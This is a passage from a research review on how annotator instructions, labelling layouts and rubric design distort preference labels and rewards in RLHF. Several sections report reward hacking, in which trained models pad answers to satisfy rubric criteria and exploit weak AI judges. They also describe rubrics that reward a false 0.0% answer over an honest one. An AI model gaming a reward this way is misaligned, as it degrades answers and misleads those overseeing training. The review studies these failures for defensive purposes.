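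Training didn't always carry over to a new task. When people learned a measure in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game, those taught partial return kept using it, but those taught regret chose much as untrained people did. The team suspects that calculating regret had tired them out. Even when training worked, it didn't always improve the learned reward. People taught partial return followed it closely in the delivery game, but the rewards learned from their choices were worse than those learned from untrained people's choices. The team attributes this to the measure, since partial returns can leave the underlying reward ambiguous.

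Some of these shifts occur because people are answering different questions. A person can sensibly say that path A has better immediate outcomes and path B reflects better decisions. The shifts become artifacts when a developer treats the answers as interchangeable and feeds them to the same algorithm. Asking people which path they "prefer" doesn't avoid the problem, because they then have to decide for themselves what to judge. In these experiments, their choices matched regret more closely than partial return, which most algorithms assume.

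The results also don't apply directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that RLHF usually treats a chatbot's whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the differences between these measures.

### Five versions of a labelling screen

Kern and colleagues used a larger sample and also trained models on the resulting labels, though their study isn't about RLHF. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a screen for labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. All five groups read the same definitions and examples and labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet in each version. Only the layout and the order of the questions differed, so this was not a test of wording.

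The team then trained language models to predict each version's labels and tested them on the labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

| Version of the screen | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
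| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

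People applied each label least often when both appeared on the same screen, probably because they could leave a box unticked without thinking about it, whereas a separate question required an answer. When people labelled all their tweets for one quality and then again for the other, they marked more tweets as offensive if they judged offensiveness first (59.0%) rather than second (54.4%). They may have been tired by the second round.

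The layout also affected what the models learned about offensive language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the predictions of the model trained on the single-screen labels agreed with those of the other four models at 0.68 to 0.75. Those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no version stood out.

These models did no better when the test labels came from the same version as their training labels, unlike the reward models in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. One explanation is that the layout mostly changed how readily people applied a label, and had less effect on which qualities they looked for. Such a change would largely cancel out when annotators compare two answers on the same screen.

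### What developers told annotators

Developers' instructions to annotators range from one word to many pages, and some aren't public. In its public repository for InstructGPT, OpenAI lists the instructions it gave to contractors who evaluated the finished models and to those who labelled toxic text, but none for the rankings that trained the reward model. The repository therefore doesn't show what those annotators were told about length, accuracy or tone.

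For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic asked workers for a simpler judgment. Workers asked a model for help or advice and chose the "more helpful" of two replies. They mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, including how much length, accuracy and tone should count. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the "more harmful" one. The researchers kept a comparison only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference.

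To train a model to be harmless, developers have to reverse the labels from those separate conversations, so that a vote for the more harmful reply becomes a vote for the other one. This assumes that people asked to pick the better of two options would choose the one they leave when asked to pick the worse. Shafir tested that assumption in his custody problem, with disputed results. Anthropic didn't compare the two questions. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes these workers as labelling the more helpful or more harmless reply, so anyone who reads only that paper won't learn about the reversal.

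The original researchers later regretted their choice for a different reason. Having workers choose the more harmful reply pushed the conversations in a harmful direction, and the researchers believed this had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised other developers to have workers mostly choose the reply that improves the conversation.

Instructions can also affect how a finished model scores in an evaluation. For *Constitutional AI*, workers compared several models' replies and were told to prefer the less evasive one when two were equally harmless. The paper gives this instruction as the reason a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless didn't differ more in their harmlessness scores. That is plausible, since a model can easily be harmless by refusing to answer, but confirming it would require a second group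 of workers who weren't given the instruction.

Wang and colleagues published much more detailed guidelines for HelpSteer3. Annotators rated each answer on five qualities before stating a preference, and the guidelines ranked the qualities by importance.

- Length should usually have no direct effect on the preference. Annotators should penalize irrelevant detail as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of completeness. If two answers are otherwise tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.
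- Accuracy and following the user's request come right after overall helpfulness. The size of an error matters more than the number of errors. For a question about who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city beats one with only the winner wrong. Annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but not another AI.
- Tone has no rule of its own. Annotators should prefer answers that are easier to read, including through suitable lists and tables, and should mark unwarranted changes of style. The guidelines don't mention confidence, warmth or flattery, though they do favour answers that point out a false premise in the question.

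Under these guidelines, a preference for short answers in close cases would reflect a rule the developer chose. This would be a defect only if the labels were meant to show what people themselves like.

The guidelines also told annotators to make their preferences consistent with their helpfulness scores, using "slightly better" for answers at most one point apart and "much better" for answers at least two points apart. HelpSteer3's guidelines built on those of HelpSteer2-Preference. If the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had the same rule, part of the close agreement between their scores and preferences came from following it.

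Annotators still thought about length. They wrote a sentence or two to justify each preference, and 31% of these justifications contained words such as "concise", "detailed" or "longer". The figure was 38% in the coding tasks. Wang and colleagues think this was because coding annotators also had to check whether the code contained enough comments. If so, the instruction drew attention to a feature, but the coding tasks also had different annotators and the longest answers, which could also explain the higher figure. A mention of length also doesn't show which way length influenced the choice.

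*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, because the goal was to learn how much people like answers that use personal details from earlier conversations. The instructions avoided implying that more personalization was better. This is a sensible way to learn about people's tastes, but it gives up control over how participants interpret the question.

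None of these projects tested the effect of its instructions. To find out whether HelpSteer3's rule about ties reduces the reward for length, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to guidelines with or without the rule, have them judge the same pairs, and train a reward model on each set of labels. No published experiment seems to have done this for a rule about length, accuracy or tone. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, discussed earlier, varied the wording of the instructions but tried to keep their meaning the same.

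### More instructions, better labels?

The closest experiment with human annotators is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from the company Skywork AI. The same annotators labelled three sets of answers, with a different amount of support for each, and the team trained a reward model on each set. The models' scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain over the starting model |
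|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also guidelines and a description of the task and the qualities it calls for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other AI models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The guidelines and descriptions appear to add 0.7 points, but this may not be a real gain. When the team trained reward models on the three sets before the experiment, the scores already differed by up to 0.6 points. The full procedure made a larger difference, probably because annotators could check facts. Even if the 0.7-point gain is real, we can't tell whether the guidelines or the AI-generated task descriptions caused it, because annotators received both together.

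Instructions are easier to vary when the annotator is an AI. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score answers from 0 to 9 under six prompts. They turned the scores into preferences, which they used to train a smaller language model without a separate reward model. They tested the smaller model on five benchmarks, and repeated the experiment with a different AI annotator and with a different set of user requests. The table shows average benchmark scores out of 100. Before this training, the model scored 34.0.

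| Prompt for the AI annotator | Main experiment | Different annotator | Different requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer, no guidelines | 43.5 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| Score two answers together, no guidelines | 41.5 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| Two answers, brief guidelines | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.2 |
| Two answers, explain before scoring | 41.8 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| Two answers, brief guidelines and explanation | 41.2 | 41.0 | 41.9 |
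| Two answers, explanation and a checklist for each request | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.5 |

(The paper gives 40.04 for the brief guidelines and explanation with the different annotator, but its scores on the five benchmarks average 41.04.)

The brief guidelines did little more than define scores of 8 or 9 as exceptional and 0 or 1 as severely inadequate. Adding them to the basic prompt helped in one experiment and hurt in two, always by about half a point or less, so they probably had little effect. The checklist prompt performed worst in all three experiments. He and colleagues conclude that simple prompts are best because they let the annotator use its own judgment.

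That conclusion depends on the benchmark. Compared with the prompt that had brief guidelines and an explanation, the checklist lowered scores on two benchmarks where other AI models grade the answers, by 1.3 to 3.8 points on WildBench and 1.9 to 3.5 on ArenaHard. On LiveBench, where the questions have verifiable answers, it raised scores in all three experiments, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. The checklist may therefore have made the trained model a little more correct but less appealing to AI judges. This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences are small and each prompt had one training run per experiment.

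The experiment also doesn't cover guidelines for annotators who score one answer at a time, because He and colleagues added guidelines only to the prompts that showed two answers. A much smaller model wrote the checklists, and better checklists might have helped.

### Stating the criterion

At a more basic level, guidelines can matter because many comparisons have no correct choice until someone specifies what the response is for. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the example of explaining why the sky is blue. A technical explanation is better for a physics student and a simple one for a five-year-old, so an annotator who doesn't know who is asking has to guess which to prefer.

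Let *z* be the situation an annotator imagines. The share of annotators who choose answer *A* is then an average over the situations that come to mind:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,P(A\text{ beats }B\mid x,z)$$

Suppose that 90% of annotators would choose a technical explanation over a simple one for a student, and 30% would choose it for a child. If half imagine a student and half imagine a child, the technical explanation wins 60% of the votes. Now suppose that a line in the instructions about being easy to understand leads 80% of annotators to imagine a child. Their views about what suits each reader haven't changed, but the technical explanation's share falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, and the reward model learns to prefer the simple one.

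Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the better answer always depends on the stated criterion. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one answer draws on nutrition and history while the other draws on economics. The second answer should win under the criterion "considers the economic impact", and the first under a criterion about nutritional facts and history. Every pair has two such opposing criteria, so a judge who doesn't see the criterion can only be right half the time. Seeing it raised accuracy from about 50% to 90% for GPT-4 Turbo and 93% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model they trained on similar data reached 98.5%. In a sample of 100, people agreed with 97% of the intended answers.

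This gain is large because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset's examples so that the criterion would be decisive. Adding a criterion made much less difference on 1,000 real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the users rose from 72% to 77%, and the large Llama model's from 78% to 79%. But GPT-4 had guessed the criteria from the conversations, so the users' real purposes might have raised agreement more.

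Stating a criterion helps only if the judge follows it. In another test, Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give poor answers higher ratings. A judge that followed it would disagree with most of the Chatbot Arena votes. UltraRM, an ordinary reward model, still agreed with 72% of them, compared with 77% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction more closely but still agreed with 39%. A developer who adds a sentence about brevity to an AI judge's prompt therefore can't assume the judge will apply it.

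### What annotators believe the AI can do

Annotators' answers may also depend on what they believe about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If the car makes mistakes, an annotator who wants it to arrive safely should prefer the long road, even if the video of the cliff road shows none.

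To test whether people think this way, the team showed them pairs of videos from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Each group had 46 people after the team removed those who failed attention checks and evened out the groups.

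People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it may not describe typical annotators.

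Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the car's abilities affect preferences. Participants' written comments support part of this conclusion, since those who had seen the crash were more critical of the car's driving. But a crash could also make people more cautious about driving, no matter who or what is driving. A control group that watched a different car crash would help separate the two explanations.

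If beliefs about the system do matter, simulations by Dandekar and colleagues suggest that asking annotators to ignore those beliefs and judge only what they see can backfire. They trained an agent on artificial preferences in a small grid world with cliffs, and varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated annotator expected it to. When the agent never moved at random, it earned 7.9 points on average if the annotator expected this, and 3.5 if the annotator expected random moves half the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, it lost 8.5 points with an annotator who expected no random moves and 7.4 with one who expected the true rate. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four error rates tested.

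They recommend showing annotators typical examples of what the system currently does, including its failures. It is unclear whether that would help people judge a chatbot's answers, but annotators do seem to answer differently when they know they are training a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their responses would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

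## Rubrics whose wording sets the reward

HelpSteer3's guidelines specified which qualities mattered most, but annotators still had to decide how much weight to give each one. A rubric also sets the weights, and the reward is normally the weighted sum of an AI judge's scores on the rubric's criteria. Each prompt usually has its own rubric, often written by a language model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the training of several production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

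### From a checklist to a number

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *g_k* is 1 if the judge finds that criterion *k* is true of the answer and 0 otherwise, and *w_k* is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer scores higher if it avoids those faults. The reward runs from 0 to 1.

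Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says to cover it loosely | 3 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that call for a doctor | 4 | Unmet | Met |
| Mentions pain relief | 2 | Unmet | Met |
| Warns against bursting blisters | 2 | Unmet | Met |
| Reward | | 8/16 = 0.50 | 16/16 = 1.00 |

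The long answer also recommends putting butter on the burn, which is bad advice, but no criterion covers it. Adding the criterion "recommends butter" with a weight of −4 still leaves the long answer ahead, with 16/20 (0.80) to the short answer's 12/20 (0.60). The penalty would have to exceed 8 points to put the short answer first.

Small differences in wording can also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judge that an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, except when the criterion lists examples after "such as", "for example" or "including". If a criterion lists lower thermostat settings, LED bulbs and unplugged devices, an answer must therefore include all three, but it needs only one if the criterion is ways to save electricity "such as" these.

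### What training on rubrics did to medical answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of criteria written by language models. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but took no part in the training. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on 92% in each subject.

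Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score stands for. The team first looked for hacking that exploited the judge's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted answers that were on the right topic but lacked the specific claim.

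A better judge didn't remove the problem. The team took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. The panel did this once with the rubric and once without it. On 432 prompts, both methods produced a majority winner. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of these prompts; without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 82%. (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%; the difference may come from ties, which its table of counts leaves out.)

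In the comparison without a rubric, judges saw each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected the content of the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or being correct. During training, satisfaction of presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, though other kinds of reward also tend to make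 answers longer.

The model never saw the rubric, so adding material was a sensible way to meet more of its criteria. The panel gave the untrained model a reward of 0.75 when it could read the medical criteria before answering and 0.25 when it couldn't. The run with GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38. Most of the untrained model's low score therefore came from answering without the criteria.

The gains in presence criteria and the decline in quality occurred together, but these results don't show that one caused the other. The team did only one training run for each combination of subject and judge. They also found a smaller decline on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and noted that its rubrics are more balanced. But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges rating overall quality didn't see them, so their balance can't explain why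 quality fell less.

### The same criteria, combined differently

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure by collecting easier points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much this matters by keeping the criteria and changing how a judge combines them. One method puts related criteria into groups, and a group counts only if the answer satisfies all of them:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j W_j\prod_{i\in I_j}q_i}{\sum_j W_j},\qquad W_j=\sum_{i\in I_j}|w_i|.$$

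Here *I_j* is a group of criteria, and *q_i* is 1 when the answer meets criterion *i*. When a criterion describes a fault, the answer meets it by avoiding that fault.

In the burn example, cooling, covering and not recommending butter could form one group with a weight of 12, and the other three criteria a second group with a weight of 8. The short answer completes the first group and gets 0.60. The long answer completes only the second and gets 0.40, although it beat the short one by 0.80 to 0.60 when the same criteria and weights were summed. Grouping can't penalise an error that no criterion mentions, so without the criterion about butter, the long answer would complete both groups.

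The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on general criteria that physicians agreed on and that training didn't use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers on both sets of criteria. Results for the trained models are averages of three runs.

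| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with a failure clause for each | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the judge combined the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, or slightly more when it gave one overall score. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. These results are good evidence that the weighted sum causes some of the loss, but well over half remained under every alternative.

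Grouping changes the judge's task as well as the scoring arithmetic, because the judge reads several criteria together and returns one verdict. Giving partial credit for each rewritten group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3). The benefit may therefore come from having the judge consider related criteria together rather than from the all-or-nothing rule.

The weighted sum's incentives were visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the same size of change as paraphrasing an answer produced. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

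Results differed in other subjects. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while regrouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5. In creative and other writing, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

### Adding a penalty for useless or false sentences

The usual rubric reward measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Their reward, called FORK, combines the two:

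$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, a low value of either measure keeps the reward low. Suppose all four sentences of the short answer about burns are useful and correct. Its precision is 1 and its recall on the original five criteria is 0.5, so its reward is 0.67. If only eight of the long answer's 20 sentences are necessary and correct, its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1, so its reward is 0.57.

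A judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the rubric's criteria. The sentences that address a criterion share one unit of credit, so repeating a point earns little. The judge then sets a threshold for how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 model on the same medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. They measured how often each trained model beat the untrained one in a similar comparison without a rubric, judged by GPT-5.4.

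| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two extra criteria, on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier weights on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Precision from direct questions about each sentence | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
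| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two extra criteria covered what the rubrics had left out, requiring that answers contain no padding, repetition or false statements. They made little difference, probably because each judged the answer only as a whole and its score was added to about 25 others. Judging whether each sentence was necessary and correct, and using the result to limit the reward, helped far more. A developer who finds an omission in a rubric may therefore have to change how the reward is calculated as well as add criteria.

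The win rates depend on the judge's instructions, though. Both studies used a judge prompt with instructions to pay particular attention to factual errors and to score a response listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. So even without a rubric, the judge applies a standard that works against long answers. When Ryu and colleagues used another prompt, one variant of their method won 88.6% of comparisons, up from 20.7%. They didn't report how the standard weighted sum did under the second prompt.

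The results also depend on the choice of judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained on a weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse overall is therefore much stronger for medicine than for science.

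### Rubrics that demand an unsupported answer

Some rubrics reward a false claim. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 tasks in which the user presses for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. In one, the user wants a single probability, to one decimal place and without hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and gives no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain why it can't provide one.

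A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for this task that gave 15 of 100 points for avoiding hedges and another 20 for putting the chance of prevention at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. But a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested 11 rubric-writing models on 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric's criteria and wrote an answer designed to score well, and a smaller Claude model scored it. A checker then compared the answer with a certificate that listed which claims the evidence allowed and which it ruled out. The rubric failed if an answer that violated the certificate scored at least as high as an honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% to 26%.

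On 45 especially difficult tasks, the failure rate was at least 36% for every model's rubrics, but zero for reference rubrics written to match the certificates. The zero is partly guaranteed, because the certificates also define what counts as a violation. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced their failure rates from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%, but only the last change was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote six rubrics for each of these tasks from the same instructions. On 27 of the 45 tasks, some of its rubrics failed and others did not, so whether dishonesty earned a higher reward could depend on which draft the developer used.

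The rates are uncertain, since using a different model as the checker changed the failure rate for one set of 45 answers from 33% to 76%. The experiment also involved no training. The model writing the dishonest answers could read the rubric, whereas a model in training has to discover by trial and error what scores well.

### The case for writing the standard down

Researchers could find these faults because the criteria were written down. They could add up the weight on presence and absence, or point to the line that awarded 20 points for 0.0%. Asking a judge only which answer is better leaves its standard hidden. Shan and Shao emphasise that rubrics are interpretable in this way and let developers control which qualities to reward.

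A written standard can also be corrected. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a vague rubric that asks for a helpful, factual and clear reply. A judge using it may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. The team had one model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. They then revised the criteria, for example by stating what not to reward or by capping the score when something essential was missing. The share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement among judges.

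That is a real improvement, though more than a third of the attacks still worked. The improvement also depends on judges following the text. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) offers some encouragement, since three Claude models gave the same verdict on 97% to 98% of 4,806 checks, even as the checklist changed. But models from one family may share mistakes.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of medical criteria while leaving the answers unchanged, so the judge should have reversed every verdict. It reversed its verdict for only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but the researchers checked them by hand. A judge that ignores its criteria this often would also ignore many of a developer's corrections to them.

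### Telling wording, omissions and weak judges apart

The cleanest evidence is about the judge, because researchers can replace it and keep everything else the same. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The weaker judge therefore seems to account for more than half of the decline in those runs.

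*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between judges. As a medical model was trained, GPT-4o-mini's score for its answers on a separate test rose to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the same criteria to the same answers, but its score peaked at 31% and then fell. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each training step raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The wording of the criteria hadn't changed, so part of the problem must come from rewarding the same items at every step.

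Researchers could test the effect of omissions from a rubric by adding criteria for the specific errors a model makes, then training again with the same judge and formula. Ryu and colleagues' experiment, with its two general criteria, is a weak version of this test. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest targeted negative criteria as a next step.

Wording is a separate question. A rubric that leaves out accuracy sets a different standard from one that includes it, so the difference between their rewards isn't an artifact in the sense used here. A difference between two rubrics with the same meaning is. Several studies have looked for such differences in judges' scores:

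- *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* gave five models five equivalent versions of each judging prompt. Agreement between versions averaged 0.69 on the kappa scale for whether an answer followed from the evidence, but only 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89.
- Roy and colleagues paraphrased the criteria from six methods of producing rubrics. Even for the most stable method, the scores before and after paraphrasing had a rank correlation of only 0.70.
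- *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept the definitions. In all 35 combinations of judge and test, the converted scores matched the originals no better than a simple repeat did, and often worse.
- *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics. Scores changed more when the judge worked directly from the text than when the researchers first turned the rubric into a fixed specification.

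These studies show that wording affects scores, especially on subjective questions, but not how much it affects a trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to measuring this by training a science model on criteria that had been rewritten one by one, which recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness. Because it tested only one rewrite, it can't show how much results vary among equivalent rewrites.

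A direct test would be to write every rubric in several ways that people consider equivalent, train a model on each version, and repeat each run to measure ordinary variation. If a paraphrase raises some scores and lowers others, much of its effect could cancel out over thousands of prompts. Stock phrases are a greater risk. Yang and colleagues point out that criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many rubrics, and a model that always opens with a bulleted summary may satisfy them whatever the rest of the answer contains. If "well-organized" leads a judge to look for bullet points and "easy to follow" doesn't, using "well-organized" would push the reward in the same direction on every prompt where it appears.

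## How distorted labels pass into the reward and the model's behaviour

Three things could limit the harm from a phrase or layout that pushes judgments in one direction, but experiments and some algebra suggest that none of them is reliable. Annotators might notice the wrong labels, developers might see the problem when they test the reward model, or training might ignore small differences in reward.

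### Do annotators notice a wrong label?

In a 2005 psychology experiment, people chose between two faces and then explained their choice, but the experimenters sometimes showed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for the same effect in people judging AI answers.

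Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a dataset Anthropic released. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer alone and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that mentioned Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

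This participant wasn't typical. Wu had AI raters work out which answer each justification described.

| What the justification did | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was the wrong answer | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer on the page | 21% |
| Was too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, people clearly defended the answer they had rejected. More often, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice.

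Some of them may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When they later saw all the pairs, they picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, with faces, people picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. An older study with typed explanations, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), found that people reported 17% of swaps at once, but 75% of participants had reported at least one by the end. In Wu's experiment too, nine people who never objected described the trick afterwards.

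Wu replies, fairly, that silent doubts make no difference to a developer, who only collects labels. A more basic objection is that the experiment tests whether people remember unfamiliar text that has just disappeared from the screen. Someone can have a good reason for choosing an answer and still forget how it was worded. Real annotation platforms also don't swap answers. They record the choice when the annotator makes it, and Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers in view. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

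It does suggest that developers shouldn't count on annotators to catch errors by reviewing or justifying their labels. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset of AI answers. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

AI judges have a different weakness, which is that some accept false statements about which answer they chose. Wu asked 15 language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to choose between two answers, and then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. When the models could reread the reasons they had just given, nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models had stated only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's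 acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still rejected the false statement nearly every time.

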